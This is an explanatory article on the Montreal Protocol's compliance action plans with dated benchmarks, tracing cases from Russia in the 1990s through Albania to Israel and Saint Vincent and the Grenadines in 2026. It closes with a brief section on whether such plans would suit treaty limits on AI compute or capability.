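# Compliance action plans with dated benchmarks: the Montreal and Kyoto record, and whether such plans suit limits on AI

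## What a compliance action plan is

A compliance action plan is a set of dated steps, accepted by a treaty body, for bringing a country back within its treaty limits. Any treaty that caps a quantity needs a way to respond when a member exceeds the cap, and such a plan is one of the gentler responses. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, have negotiated these plans since 1995. They call them "plans of action", and each benchmark in them is a dated, measurable target.

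A recent example is Israel, which reported in September 2025 that it had consumed 4.33 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs during 2024, against a limit of 1.60. HCFCs are a group of refrigerant gases, and an ODP-tonne is a tonne weighted by how strongly the gas depletes ozone. The government said it had exceeded the limit because a wartime emergency order had lifted import restrictions so that the armed forces and hospitals could keep old cooling systems running. In March 2026 Israel submitted a plan that capped its consumption for 2025 at the treaty limit, held it to treaty levels from 2026 and listed supporting policies, such as replacing the old equipment. The plan's only tonnage figure was for 2025, which was an odd target because that year had already ended. Consumption in 2025 came to 0.47 ODP-tonnes, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Implementation Committee under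 the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). In July 2026 a committee of ten countries forwarded a draft decision on the plan to the treaty's yearly assembly.

### How the limits work

A country's limit for each group of gases under the Protocol is a percentage of its baseline, which comes from its own figures for a reference year or years. The permitted percentage falls in steps on fixed dates. The treaty text calls these limits control measures. The first one in the *Montreal Protocol* held each country's consumption of the earliest listed gases, the CFCs, at its 1986 level. Later gases have later baselines. For HFCs, the newest group, which the parties added in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, many developing countries use their figures for 2020, 2021 and 2022. Zambia's HFC limit for 2024 was a freeze at 100 percent of its baseline. Reductions in HCFCs are much further along, and developing countries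 as a group had a target of 32.5 percent of baseline for 2025.

Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports. Officials can therefore calculate it from factory and customs records, without measuring how much gas leaks from air conditioners. A cylinder imported in December counts toward that year's consumption even if it is still in a warehouse at the end of the year. The limits exclude some uses. The largest is feedstock, which is gas that a factory turns into another chemical. UNEP puts production for feedstock at 2.16 million metric tons in 2024.

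Tajikistan, for example, exceeded its 2023 limit on HFC consumption by about 8 percent. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) records the country's HFC baseline as 446,600 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, a unit that weights each gas by its warming effect. The 2023 limit was 95 percent of that baseline, or 424,270 tonnes. Tajikistan reported consuming 457,613 tonnes, which was 33,343 tonnes over the limit.

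### From an excess to a plan

Most cases that end in a plan follow the same order. Yearly data show an excess, the country explains it, and the country and the committee agree on a plan with benchmarks. The assembly then adopts the plan in a decision, and later data show whether the country is keeping to it.

The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff in Nairobi, first compares each country's figures with its limits. Countries must send it their figures by 30 September of the following year, and by July 2026 every member except Armenia had reported for 2024. When a figure exceeds a limit and no permitted use accounts for the difference, the Secretariat writes to the country. Under the non-compliance procedure, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), the country has three months to answer, or longer if the circumstances require it. If it doesn't answer, or if letters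 and diplomacy don't resolve the matter, the Secretariat takes the case to the Implementation Committee. Another member can also start a case with a written complaint backed by evidence, or a country can report itself, as Israel did, if it cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts".

All of this relies heavily on figures that countries supply about themselves, a real weakness that the parties recognize. The Ozone Secretariat reported that at their meeting in November 2026 the parties were still discussing a gap between the emissions of the gas HFC-23 that countries report and the amount found in the atmosphere.

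The Implementation Committee, which handled Israel's plan, consists of ten countries. The parties to the Protocol elect them for two-year terms, taking geographical balance into account, and the Committee normally meets twice a year. It began as a temporary committee, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance Procedure*, and the parties later made it permanent. It examines cases and drafts recommendations. The 1998 rules also require it to identify the facts and possible causes of each case "as best it can", a duty missing from the earlier version in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*. It can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation, and a Secretariat official told the Committee in July 2026 that, as far as he knew, it had never done so. A country with a case before the Committee may join the discussion but takes no part in writing the recommendation,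 even if it is one of the ten.

Under the procedure, the Committee must look for an "amicable solution" that respects the treaty's provisions. In practice, it spends much of its time bargaining over dates. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean state, reported 45,975 tonnes of HFCs for 2024 against a limit of 25,280. It blamed a volcanic eruption, the pandemic and the building boom that followed, and first proposed to return to compliance in 2034. Many Committee members thought this far too slow, and one suggested that the plan end in 2029. The country argued that a large amount of its HFC-based equipment would reach the end of its life by 2035, and that a transition lasting until then would limit the strain on its small economy. The parties still asked for a revision, and in June 2026 the country submitted a plan to comply by 2027.

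Only the Meeting of the Parties, the yearly assembly of all members, can take a binding decision on a case. The Committee drafts the text, including the benchmarks. The draft for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines allows no more than 36,002 tonnes in 2026 and holds the country to the treaty's limits from 2027 on. It also lists policies, including closer monitoring and enforcement of the licensing and quota systems and compulsory training for technicians. After adoption, the Committee checks each year's data against the plan, sometimes for many years. Kazakhstan's plan for HCFCs runs to 2030. In late 2025 the Committee noted that the country had kept to the plan for 2024, and in July 2026 it was asking for the 2025 figures.

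This process is slow. Israel's excess built up during 2024, was reported to the Secretariat in September 2025 and went to an assembly that met in November 2026, 22 months after the end of 2024.

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' "incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of meeting the treaty's limits. These countries, which the treaty calls Article 5 parties, also have later deadlines than rich ones. Donors refill the Fund every three years, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) explains. For 2027 to 2029 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million is carried over from earlier years. The Implementation Committee exchanges information with the Fund's managers while it works on recommendations, and a developing country's plan often depends on a project that the Fund pays for. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, for instance,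 has had about $2.1 million approved in total, and it drew up its revised plan with UNEP, one of the agencies that carry out the Fund's projects. Israel is not an Article 5 party and pays for its own compliance.

### Assistance, caution and suspension

The parties also have a list of responses to non-compliance, which appears in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* and runs to three items:

- Item A is assistance: help with collecting and reporting data, technical and financial aid, technology transfer and training.
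- Item B is a caution.
- Item C is the suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, including those that concern trade, production, consumption and access to funding.

The list is "indicative", so it gives the parties examples of what they might do and leaves them to choose. Neither the list nor the procedure's 16 paragraphs mention a plan of action, although it is the ozone treaty's central remedy. The nearest legal basis in the procedure is the parties' power to "call for steps to bring about full compliance". Otherwise, plans of action rest on practice that developed case by case. The Ozone Secretariat's *Primer for Members* (2024), a guide for new Committee members, says that the Committee relies a good deal on "custom and precedent".

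The draft decision on Israel follows what is now standard wording. As long as Israel is working toward and meeting the control measures, the other parties should treat it like a member in good standing. It should continue to receive assistance under item A, though this looks like boilerplate, since Israel cannot draw on the Fund. Under item B, the draft cautions Israel that if it fails to return to compliance, the parties will consider item C, which might mean making sure that exporters stop supplying it with HCFCs. The parties had made such threats for three decades before they first carried one out in November 2025, when they suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea.

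### Penalties, new deadlines and mistaken figures

Under a plan, a country is asked only to end its breach, whereas a penalty would take something from it. Israel exceeded its limit by 2.73 ODP-tonnes in 2024, and the draft decision does not oblige it to make up the difference by consuming less in later years. Lawyers call this kind of response facilitative, as opposed to coercive. The chapter *New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy* bases the legitimacy of newer treaty procedures on facilitation and on ruling out far-reaching suspensions of a member's rights. The older Montreal procedure does not fit that description neatly, because item C backs its facilitative plans with the possibility of suspension, a coercive measure.

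An amended deadline differs from a benchmark because it changes the obligation. The parties sometimes change the schedule for everybody, as they did in 1992 when they tightened the existing controls, and the later deadlines for developing countries are part of the treaty itself. A country that meets an amended deadline has complied, but meeting a benchmark does not by itself count as compliance. The plan for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines has a benchmark of 36,002 tonnes, but the country's limit stays at 25,280, and the same draft decision records that the country was in non-compliance. In return for keeping to its plan, the country gets patience and continued help, but the other parties can still act on the original limit if it fails.

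For a country, a plan can be hard to distinguish from an extension. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines cut its consumption to 17,599 tonnes in 2025, well within the limit, through import restrictions that left too little gas for servicing existing equipment. It then raised its quota for 2026. For that year, the plan works much like a temporary extension, whatever its legal status.

Countries that appear to have exceeded their limits often turn out to have complied. UNEP names sixteen countries with possible excesses for 2024. Six corrected their data and two obtained revised baselines, which showed that all eight were within their limits. Only Israel and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had submitted new plans by July 2026. The other six cases were unresolved; Saint Lucia's, for example, was on hold under a decision about countries whose HFC baselines the pandemic had affected. The Meeting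 of the Parties formally declared Zambia in non-compliance because its figures showed 1,166,837 tonnes of HFCs against a limit of 699,513. Zambia then discovered that it had counted refrigerant blends twice, once as blends and once as their separate ingredients, and the Committee closed the case without a plan.

Baselines can be just as unreliable, and because every limit is a percentage of the baseline, an old error carries forward for years. Belize found that a unit conversion mistake had made its 2021 figure about ten times too high. A country that wants a revision must support it with documents such as invoices, customs papers or survey reports, which makes it harder to escape a breach by changing the baseline. Mali has asked for an increase of 273.5 percent, but the Committee found its evidence, signed declarations from importers, insufficient. Even if the parties granted the whole increase,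 Mali's limit would be about 1.49 million tonnes, below the 1.77 million it reported for 2024, so it may well need a plan anyway.

### Limits on AI

The same problem would arise under a treaty that capped artificial intelligence, whether by compute or by capability. A compute limit is a ceiling on the computation used to train an AI model, or on the AI chips that a country holds or runs. Training computation is usually counted in FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations that a computer performs over the whole training run. A capability limit is a ceiling on what a model can do in tests, whatever computation produced it. A compute limit looks much like an ozone limit, because it is a number that a country could exceed by 8 percent. That makes a plan with dated benchmarks a natural response when a country goes over. But the count of refrigerant consumption restarts from zero each January,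 while a model that a developer trained above the limit still exists the next year. A capability limit also has no obvious quantity that a plan could reduce in steps.

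## The first plans, for Russia and its neighbours, 1990 to 2002

The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 had not agreed on what to do if a country broke it. David Victor recounts in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (1996) that the United States proposed a detailed procedure in the last stage of the talks, and that some European delegates saw this as a tactic to clutter the agenda. The negotiators ran out of time and wrote a short article that left the matter for later.

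In 1989 the parties to the Montreal Protocol asked a group of legal experts, chaired by Patrick Széll of the United Kingdom, to design a procedure for handling non-compliance. The group had no model to copy, so it worked out what functions the procedure would have to perform and designed it around them. The parties adopted the procedure in June 1990, with a committee of five countries. They made it interim because Norway and some others wanted a tougher one.

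Norway got little of what it wanted. When the experts met again in Geneva in April 1991, they agreed unanimously that the committee should only advise. Many of them liked the idea of listing possible responses to a breach but firmly opposed calling these sanctions, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1991). Their examples of possible causes of a breach included disagreement over what the treaty meant, a shortage of money and accident, but not a government's preference to keep producing.

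Some of this caution was self-interested. Victor reports that American support for a strong procedure weakened from 1990, because the United States did not want to be found in breach over its payments to the Multilateral Fund. Several Latin American countries distrusted strict supervision, and countries that doubted they could meet the limits had reason to prefer a weak procedure. The parties adopted the permanent version of the procedure in November 1992. It doubled the committee to ten countries and added the list of assistance, caution and suspension, which Victor expected to have no effect on behaviour.

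For its first few years, the Implementation Committee dealt mostly with missing data. In 1994, 51 developing countries were late with their baseline figures. In 1993, the Committee had invited nine persistent offenders to explain themselves, and five produced their figures at or shortly before the meeting. This work was useful, but reporting figures is easier than closing a factory.

### Russia asks for five more years

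The Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol in 1988 on the same terms as Western countries, and Russia ratified a stricter version within a month of the Soviet Union's dissolution. In November 1992 the parties brought forward the deadline for industrialized countries to phase out CFCs to 1 January 1996, with a few exceptions. They used a type of change that binds members without a fresh ratification.

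Russia stayed within its limits through 1995 largely because industrial output had collapsed and CFC use had fallen with it, as Russian officials conceded. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, points out that the underlying industry had not changed, which left Russia to choose between holding down output, paying for imported substitutes and breaking the treaty. Much depended on this choice, because Russia had made 110,000 of the 125,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances that the Soviet Union produced in 1990 and was the main supplier to at least 20 countries in the region.

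Russia gave a first warning in October 1994. In May 1995 it issued a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine saying that they might not meet their obligations. Russia also asked for a five-year grace period. The five countries intended to take the request straight to the Meeting of the Parties, a more political body than the Committee. The Committee instead treated the statement as a self-report under the non-compliance procedure, which nobody had made before, and considered the five cases separately. Poland expected to comply. Bulgaria's estimates were a worst case, and the parties took no action on it for a year; it later reported a small excess of 1.6 ODP-tonnes for 1997. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine had to produce plans.

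Russia also argued on legal grounds that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol, and that the Soviet collapse was force majeure, an event beyond a state's control that can excuse it from its treaty obligations. The first argument was weak because Russia had itself ratified the 1990 amendments. Werksman concludes that Russia raised these points mainly to win sympathy. Russia had a better complaint about fairness, because it owed contributions to a fund that could pay for projects in Brazil, even though Brazil was richer by some measures.

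The Committee first replied in August 1995, saying that a decree from the Russian government was a start but not enough to support a recommendation. It asked for production and consumption figures, a schedule for returning to compliance and a list of recycling plants, according to UNEP's *Recommendations of the Implementation Committee of the Montreal Protocol (1990-2000)* (2002). The Committee had already asked Russia for baseline data several times and had said it would accept estimates, but Russia provided the figures only after the Committee refused to approve a plan without them. In December 1995 the Meeting of the Parties asked for more information by the end of January, including how Russia would finance the phase-out and enforce its trade rules. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* also required Russia to report its progress every year.

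Russia did not get a grace period. The Committee noted that nothing in the Protocol allowed an extension for a single country, and the Meeting of the Parties did not create one. But the parties took note of a "gradual" phase-out plan that ran well past 1996, so they effectively accepted that Russia would be in breach for years. Later plans have likewise accepted a period of breach.

### The quarrel over exports

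Trade caused the worst of the conflict. Developing countries could still buy CFCs legally, and Russia hoped to earn hard currency by selling recycled gas abroad. The Committee proposed that, among industrialized countries, Russia sell only to those in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Some developing countries, which Werksman describes as Russia's competitors, wanted to bar it from selling to developing countries as well.

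The compromise was vague. The parties allowed Russia to export to industrialized members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, including Belarus and Ukraine, and told it to make sure nobody there resold the gases to other parties. They only implied that sales to other industrialized countries had to stop, and they did not mention direct sales to developing countries. Belarus and Ukraine, which made none of the gases, agreed to stop exporting them.

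Russia objected at the December meeting and demanded a vote. Its delegation interpreted the list of responses as a sequence, in which the parties should try assistance and then a caution before any measure affecting trade. The Secretariat answered that, by the meeting's practice, one objection did not prevent a consensus, and the parties adopted the decision over Russia's dissent. They had overridden a lone objector only once before, when Japan had a technical reservation. Russia reserved the right to reconsider how it would carry out the Protocol.

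Whether this was a sanction is debatable. Victor thought it could be read as the first substantial trade sanction under the treaty, and Werksman could find no legal basis for a ban except the power to suspend a member's rights. But the parties phrased the decision as a permission, did not mention suspension and acted before Russia had exceeded its limit. The 2025 suspension of North Korea's trade was a much clearer case of a sanction.

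The restrictions were also only partly effective. In 1997 the Committee found that Russia had continued production during 1996, contrary to the Protocol and the 1995 decision, and had exported new and reclaimed gas to many countries. Russia had not applied its export controls until July 1996. The Committee asked the Secretariat to check the Russian figures with the trading partners, which was one of the few ways to test them.

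### Money in instalments

Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund. Its aid came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund for environmental projects, which planned three instalments with conditions on each. The first included a grant of $8.6 million for replacing CFC propellants with hydrocarbons, and the receiving company added $5.6 million. The project's designers expected it to cut Russia's CFC consumption by 10.5 percent of the 1992 level.

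The GEF's governing council accepted the first projects before the December 1995 meeting, on the understanding that Russia would present a national phase-out plan. Russia was also to explain what it would do about its debt to the Multilateral Fund, which exceeded $54 million by April 1996. The council then froze further ozone projects. Developing countries worried that the former Soviet states would use up the GEF's money without paying into the Multilateral Fund, which was set aside for poorer members.

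The council relied on the Committee when deciding whether to release the second instalment. In March 1996 the Committee sent Russia a list of questions, including how much it had produced since 1986 and where its exports were going. The council approved the money on condition that the Ozone Secretariat first told the council's chief executive that the answers were satisfactory. At its next meeting the Committee accepted the answers and recommended faster payment, but it kept later payments conditional. The Committee had no money to offer and the GEF had no formal role in the Protocol, and none of this was in the procedure the lawyers had drafted.

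Closing the factories required separate funding. In October 1998 Russia signed a "Special Initiative" to end production, and the World Bank arranged a $26.2 million grant. edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants* reports that the GEF supplied $8.5 million and ten governments, including the United States, Japan and Germany, supplied the rest. Most of the money compensated seven enterprises, the last in Russia that could make the gases. At the time, Russia had 47 percent of the world's latent capacity to produce them.

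### The 1998 benchmarks

Russia's 1995 plan already contained benchmarks, but they were loose. The benchmark for its 1996 production of the main CFCs was 28,000 ODP-tonnes, 67 percent above the actual production of 16,770, so it put no pressure on the factories.

In 1998 the Committee asked seven of Russia's neighbours for phase-out plans with specific benchmarks that it could use to monitor them. Late that year the parties adopted decisions on all seven and on Russia, in nearly identical language, with the same promise of good standing and the same threat to supplies as in the recent draft on Israel. The parties cited the list of responses by letter, so Victor's prediction that it would have no effect looked doubtful within three years. The commitments themselves varied a lot:

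| Country | Consumption in 1996 (ODP-tonnes) | Steps along the way | End date for CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 13,955 | Main CFCs at most 6,280 in 1999; halons at most 960 | 1 June 2000 |
| Ukraine | 1,470 | None in tonnes | 1 January 2002 |
| Azerbaijan | 962 | Import licensing by 1999; none in tonnes | 1 January 2001 |
| Belarus | 600 | None in tonnes | 1 January 2000 |
| Latvia | 342 | Main CFCs at most 100 metric tonnes in 1999 | 1 January 2000 |
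| Lithuania | 295 | 86 percent below 1996 by 2000 | 1 January 2001 (the parties' hope) |
| Uzbekistan | 272 | CFCs down 40 percent by 2000 and 80 percent by 2001 | 2002 |
| Estonia | 36.5 | At most 23 by 1999; main CFCs and halons at most 14 by 2000 | 1 January 2002 |

Three of the eight had an end date but no tonnages for the years before it, so the Committee had little to check in the meantime. Belarus had sent no benchmarks at all, but its delegate told the Committee on 16 November 1998 that the cabinet had adopted a phase-out date three days earlier. The Committee later decided that benchmarks for 1997 and 1998 were unnecessary but those for 1999 onward were "very important", and it had the Secretariat write to the countries that had not supplied any.

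The parties did refuse some requests. Ukraine, whose consumption had nearly doubled between 1995 and 1996, asked to import gas until 2010 for servicing old refrigerators, and Lithuania asked to do the same until 2005. The parties turned both down and suggested recycled gas instead.

Turkmenistan's plan, taken up by the parties in 1999, was the most complete of these early ones. It limited CFC imports to 22 ODP-tonnes in 1999, 15 in 2000, 10 in 2001, 6 in 2002 and none from 2003, and set separate dates for import licensing, equipment bans and training. Dated benchmarks made it easy to see when a country fell behind, but the first response was mild. When Estonia missed a benchmark, the Committee had the Secretariat write to ask why.

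Russia missed its benchmarks for both 1999 and 2000. On 30 December 1999 it had drawn up a further list of urgent measures, and UNEP's *Decision XIII/17* treats this list as its agreed phase-out plan. In 2000 the Committee expressed serious concern about large stockpiles of CFCs, built up in Russia because the factories were expected to close. Since the Protocol counts production and trade rather than use, Russian companies could use those stocks for years without any excess appearing in the data. Under another agreement, all CFC production was to stop by 20 December 2000.

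Russia's figures for 2001 confirmed that production and consumption had ended. Russia had in effect taken the five years it asked for in 1995. In UNEP's *Decision XIV/35*, adopted in 2002, the parties noted the missed benchmarks and commended Russia for its efforts.

### Management and enforcement

While the parties were improvising all this, scholars were arguing about why countries keep treaties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. Governments negotiate terms that suit their interests, and their officials then follow the rules routinely because recalculating the benefits of every obligation would take too much effort. When a country breaks a rule, the most likely reasons are that the rule is ambiguous, that the country lacks the money or administrative ability to follow it, or that its circumstances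 have changed too fast. Punishment does little for a country that cannot comply. It also burdens the members that impose it, so they use it rarely and unevenly. On this view, a treaty body does better to make each country's performance visible, clarify disputed rules, provide help and keep asking for explanations.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to the Chayeses in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was generally high and punishment rare, but thought the Chayeses had drawn the wrong lesson. Governments choose which treaties to join, and many treaties require little more than their members would have done anyway. Downs and his colleagues called a treaty deep if it moves countries far from what they would have done without it. A country usually gains more by cheating on a deep treaty while the others comply,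 so the threatened punishment has to be larger. A good record under shallow treaties is therefore little evidence that help and dialogue would be enough for a deep one.

Russia's record up to 1995 fits this second argument well. Russia had kept within its production and consumption limits because its economy had shrunk, and it failed to comply as soon as the treaty required it to change its industry. Some neighbours had also kept within their limits because their economies had shrunk. Lithuania's consumption fell from about 6,089 tonnes in 1986 to 295 in 1996, and its government attributed much of the fall to economic turmoil.

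The Chayeses' account explains the failure better. Russia was short of money and never renounced the treaty, and the head of the Protocol's expert working group on the region expected a delay of up to four years without aid. Ambiguity played no part, since everyone understood the 1996 date. But incapacity is only part of the explanation, because Russia also had a motive to cheat. As Werksman notes, the Protocol's technical panel expected Russia to go on seeing an interest in making CFCs because it had no factories for the substitutes.

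Victor found that discussion and exposure worked when a country could comply easily, and that countries that found compliance harder acted when they also stood to lose something. Mauritania persistently failed to report its baseline data. In late 1995 the Committee recommended withdrawing its Article 5 status, and with it access to the Multilateral Fund, and Mauritania sent the data within days. Russia supplied its figures when its plan, and the GEF money behind it, depended on them. The Baltic cases fit this pattern too. Latvia and Lithuania said in 1996 that they could not afford the contributions, under $150,000 a year each, that came with ratifying the 1990 amendments. The GEF would not pay for their projects until they ratified, and both did so in 1998.

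This pressure was weaker than the kind Downs and his colleagues had in mind, because the GEF withheld a benefit rather than imposing a loss, and that works only on countries that want the benefit. When Russia missed its benchmarks, the parties did not carry out their threat against its supplies, and production ended anyway after donors had agreed to compensate the factories. Most plausibly, the conditions on aid secured the data and the plan, and the compensation got the factories to close. The threat may also have mattered, but one case is not enough to tell, since aid, threats and a shrinking economy all pushed the same way. Victor finished his study in May 1996, before Russia missed its benchmarks for 1999 and 2000, and he said that the procedure's deterrent effect was very hard to demonstrate.

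Victor's explanation for the procedure's weakness is a problem for the enforcement side. Széll had observed that the stricter a treaty's limits are, the weaker its supervision tends to be. Victor found the same in the Protocol's history, where countries that feared missing strict limits had helped to weaken the procedure. If deep commitments need strong enforcement, the governments most likely to be subject to it also have the most reason to vote against it. Victor advised negotiating the limits and the response to a breach together, instead of leaving the response for later as the negotiators did in 1987.

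## The standard plan for developing countries, 2001 to 2014

Developing countries had no cuts in CFCs to make until 1 July 1999, when the Montreal Protocol froze their consumption at its 1995 to 1997 average. They then had to reduce it to 50 percent of that baseline in 2005, 15 percent in 2007 and zero in 2010. Over the same few years, limits began to apply to their use of other chemicals, including halons (used in fire extinguishers), methyl bromide (a fumigant for soil and grain), and the solvents methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride.

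Up to 2000, the parties had taken decisions on the compliance of only twelve individual countries, all in the former Eastern bloc. UNEP's *Non-compliance by individual parties* lists no such decisions for 2000, nine for 2001, 16 for 2002 and 21 for 2003. Nearly all the countries on the 2003 list were developing countries.

In 2001 the parties dealt with the first cases together, naming fifteen developing countries whose CFC consumption in 1999 or 2000 had been above their baselines, according to UNEP's *Decision XIII/16*. None of the fifteen had answered the Secretariat's request for figures covering the first freeze period, which ran from July to June, so the parties presumed that all were in breach until the countries showed otherwise. A year later the parties presumed the same of Guatemala, Malta, Pakistan and Papua New Guinea, according to UNEP's *Decision XIV/17*. Six of the original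 fifteen, including Mongolia and the Dominican Republic, were never the subject of an individual decision, which suggests that their figures cleared them or that they got back under the freeze quickly.

Many governments had accepted a limit on imports before they had any legal power to restrict them. Ecuador, Micronesia, Turkmenistan and Armenia all gave this explanation, according to UNEP's report of the Implementation Committee's December 2005 meeting in Dakar. This is the kind of incapacity the Chayeses had in mind, although the evidence comes from the countries themselves. Other causes were harder to foresee. Sierra Leone said that power shortages in Freetown had led people to install generators and store fuel, which caused more fires and raised demand for halons.

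Some breaches were tiny. Bangladesh consumed 0.892 ODP-tonnes of methyl chloroform in 2003 against a limit of 0.8667, an excess of about 25 kilograms after weighting for ozone damage. Bangladesh still had to submit a plan, and the draft decision on its case contained the usual caution about its supplies.

The Dakar meeting lasted just over two days, with 17 existing plans on the agenda, and the Committee agreed 51 recommendations, so it is not surprising that it reused text. Most of the wording came from the 1998 decisions on Russia and its neighbours, and it was not always copied carefully. In 2001 the parties warned that "importing" countries must not contribute to a continuing breach, presumably a slip, since the 2002 version has "exporting". Australia, then a member of the Committee, complained at Dakar that apparently identical cases were producing slightly different wording, and the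 Committee asked the Secretariat to look into standard recommendations.

The later CFC steps brought fewer cases. In 2009 the parties took decisions on Bangladesh, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Saudi Arabia and Vanuatu for exceeding the 2007 limit. From 2011 to 2013 the only developing-country cases were Libya and Iraq. The decisions' opening clauses barely changed. UNEP's *Decision XXVI/15*, on North Korea in 2014, still begins with the country's record of ratifications and funding.

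### Albania's plan, clause by clause

Albania ratified the Protocol in October 1999, after the freeze had begun. The parties handled its case in two decisions, a finding of non-compliance in 2002 and a plan in 2003. In later cases they often combined the two in one decision.

Albania's CFC baseline was 41 ODP-tonnes, but it consumed 58 between July 2000 and June 2001. The parties stated in UNEP's *Decision XIV/18* that this put Albania in non-compliance with Article 2A, which covers CFCs.

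The same decision records that the Multilateral Fund had already approved $215,060 to help Albania comply. Most of the standard decisions include a similar sentence. This may be only bookkeeping, but it makes it harder for a country to argue later that it received no help.

The parties asked for a plan with "time-specific benchmarks" and suggested that it include import quotas, a ban on importing equipment that uses the gases, and other regulations to support the phase-out. The plan Albania then submitted contained quotas and an equipment ban, so the parties had already outlined the policy half of it.

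Albania committed to the yearly maximums below, which appear in UNEP's *Decision XV/26*. The treaty limits follow from the baseline of 41.

| Year | Plan's maximum (ODP-tonnes) | Treaty limit (ODP-tonnes) | Plan compared with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 68.0 | 41.0 | 27.0 above |
| 2004 | 61.2 | 41.0 | 20.2 above |
| 2005 | 36.2 | 20.5 | 15.7 above |
| 2006 | 15.2 | 20.5 | 5.3 below |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 6.2 | equal |
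| 2008 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 below |
| 2009 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 below |

The plan required almost no cuts at first. Its maximum for 2003 was one tonne below Albania's consumption in 2001, and the parties adopted it when 2003 was nearly over. The steep cuts came in 2005 and 2006, and the parties expected Albania to be back in compliance by 2006. After that, the plan was stricter than the treaty and phased out CFCs a year early. This did not offset the earlier excess, and over the seven years the plan allowed Albania 189 ODP-tonnes, a third more than the roughly 141 allowed under the treaty.

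Albania promised that by 2004 it would set up an import and export licensing system with quotas and ban imports of equipment that uses ozone-depleting substances. A government needs quotas to hold imports to a benchmark. The equipment ban works more slowly, by reducing the number of machines that will need refilling later. Both measures came into force with a decision that Albania's Council of Ministers published on 7 July 2005, at least six months late. The Committee noted them "with appreciation" and did not mention the delay.

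Albania got the same good-standing clause as in the recent draft on Israel. The clause applied to the degree that the country was "working towards and meeting the specific Protocol control measures". Taken literally, a country above its limit cannot satisfy this condition, because it is not meeting the control measures. In practice, "working towards" them has to be enough, so a country that keeps to its benchmarks gets the benefit of the clause, which is mainly continued assistance. That assistance matters much more than the status itself to a country that imports all its refrigerants and relies on the Fund.

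Finally, the parties gave Albania their usual warning that they would consider cutting off its supplies if it did not return to compliance "in a timely manner". They did not commit to a cut-off, and they set no date or tonnage that would trigger one.

The Committee was reluctant to go further even in bad cases. Azerbaijan, which was not classed as a developing country, had promised to end its CFC consumption by 2001, then 2003, then 2005, and missed all three dates. Its government ozone office had largely stopped working when international aid for it ended in 2002. At Dakar one Committee member urged the others not to rush into an export ban. The Committee agreed on a draft decision asking exporting countries to stop selling CFCs to Azerbaijan, but presented this as help with enforcing Azerbaijan's own new import ban. It left suspension under item C for the parties to consider a year later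 if Azerbaijan still had not ended its consumption.

Albania seems to have done much better. In 2005 the Committee noted its progress on CFCs and its continued efforts to comply, and by December the Committee had only Albania's late laws left to discuss. Its entry on Albania doesn't say how many tonnes the country consumed under the plan. But the parties have taken no further decision against Albania since 2003, whereas Azerbaijan and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which missed benchmarks, came before them repeatedly. This is indirect evidence that Albania kept roughly to its schedule.

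### Who writes the plan, and who checks it

The country writes the plan, usually with help from one of the Fund's agencies. The Secretariat then turns it into a draft decision and asks the country to confirm the figures. The Committee used to send the agencies out of the room while it worked on these drafts. At Dakar it let them stay, to save time, on the understanding that only members would do the drafting.

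The decisions call for a "prompt" return to compliance but do not define the word, and there was no formula for how quickly a plan had to achieve it. The Dakar cases show what the Committee and the Secretariat looked for instead.

The benchmarks had to end at or below the treaty limit. Iran's plan for methyl chloroform did not, so the Committee asked for another. Ecuador offered to hold its 2005 consumption of methyl chloroform to 1.4 ODP-tonnes. The Secretariat lowered this by about two ODP-kilograms, to 1.3979 ODP-tonnes, which is exactly 70 percent of Ecuador's baseline.

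The Secretariat also wanted a figure for every year. Kyrgyzstan, which planned to end its halon imports in 2008, also had to supply limits for 2005, 2006 and 2007. Its armed forces had been importing halon for aircraft and tanks without going through customs, and officials needed eight months to get the figures from them.

The Committee also wanted to know how the country would meet the figures. Somalia submitted a plan with yearly reductions in halons but did not reply when the Secretariat asked which regulations would achieve them. Its parliament had not been able to meet since April 2005. The Committee held the plan back and asked again.

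All this checks whether a plan is consistent more than whether it is ambitious. Several countries beat their benchmarks so easily that the figures can't have been very demanding. Nigeria's maximum for CFCs in 2004 was 3,200 ODP-tonnes, and it consumed 2,116. Pakistan was allowed 14.2 ODP-tonnes of halons that year and used 7.2. Russia had also easily beaten its benchmark for 1996. This may be partly because a government that expects trouble for missing a target will propose one it is sure to meet, and the Committee had little independent information to challenge the proposals.

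### Payments tied to the same targets

A developing country with a plan often had a second agreement, with the Executive Committee that runs the Multilateral Fund. Under the Fund's multi-year agreements, a country receives its grant in instalments and must stay within agreed consumption ceilings to get the next one. In Honduras, the ceilings for methyl bromide matched the benchmarks in its plan of action. Missing a benchmark could therefore put a country's funding at risk, even without a decision to punish it.

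The Executive Committee and the Meeting of the Parties had to keep their figures consistent. When Honduras wanted more time, the Committee declined to change its agreement with the country until the Meeting of the Parties had ruled on the plan. For Uruguay, the Committee first approved a slower schedule, subject to any different decision by the parties, and Uruguay then submitted a revised plan to match.

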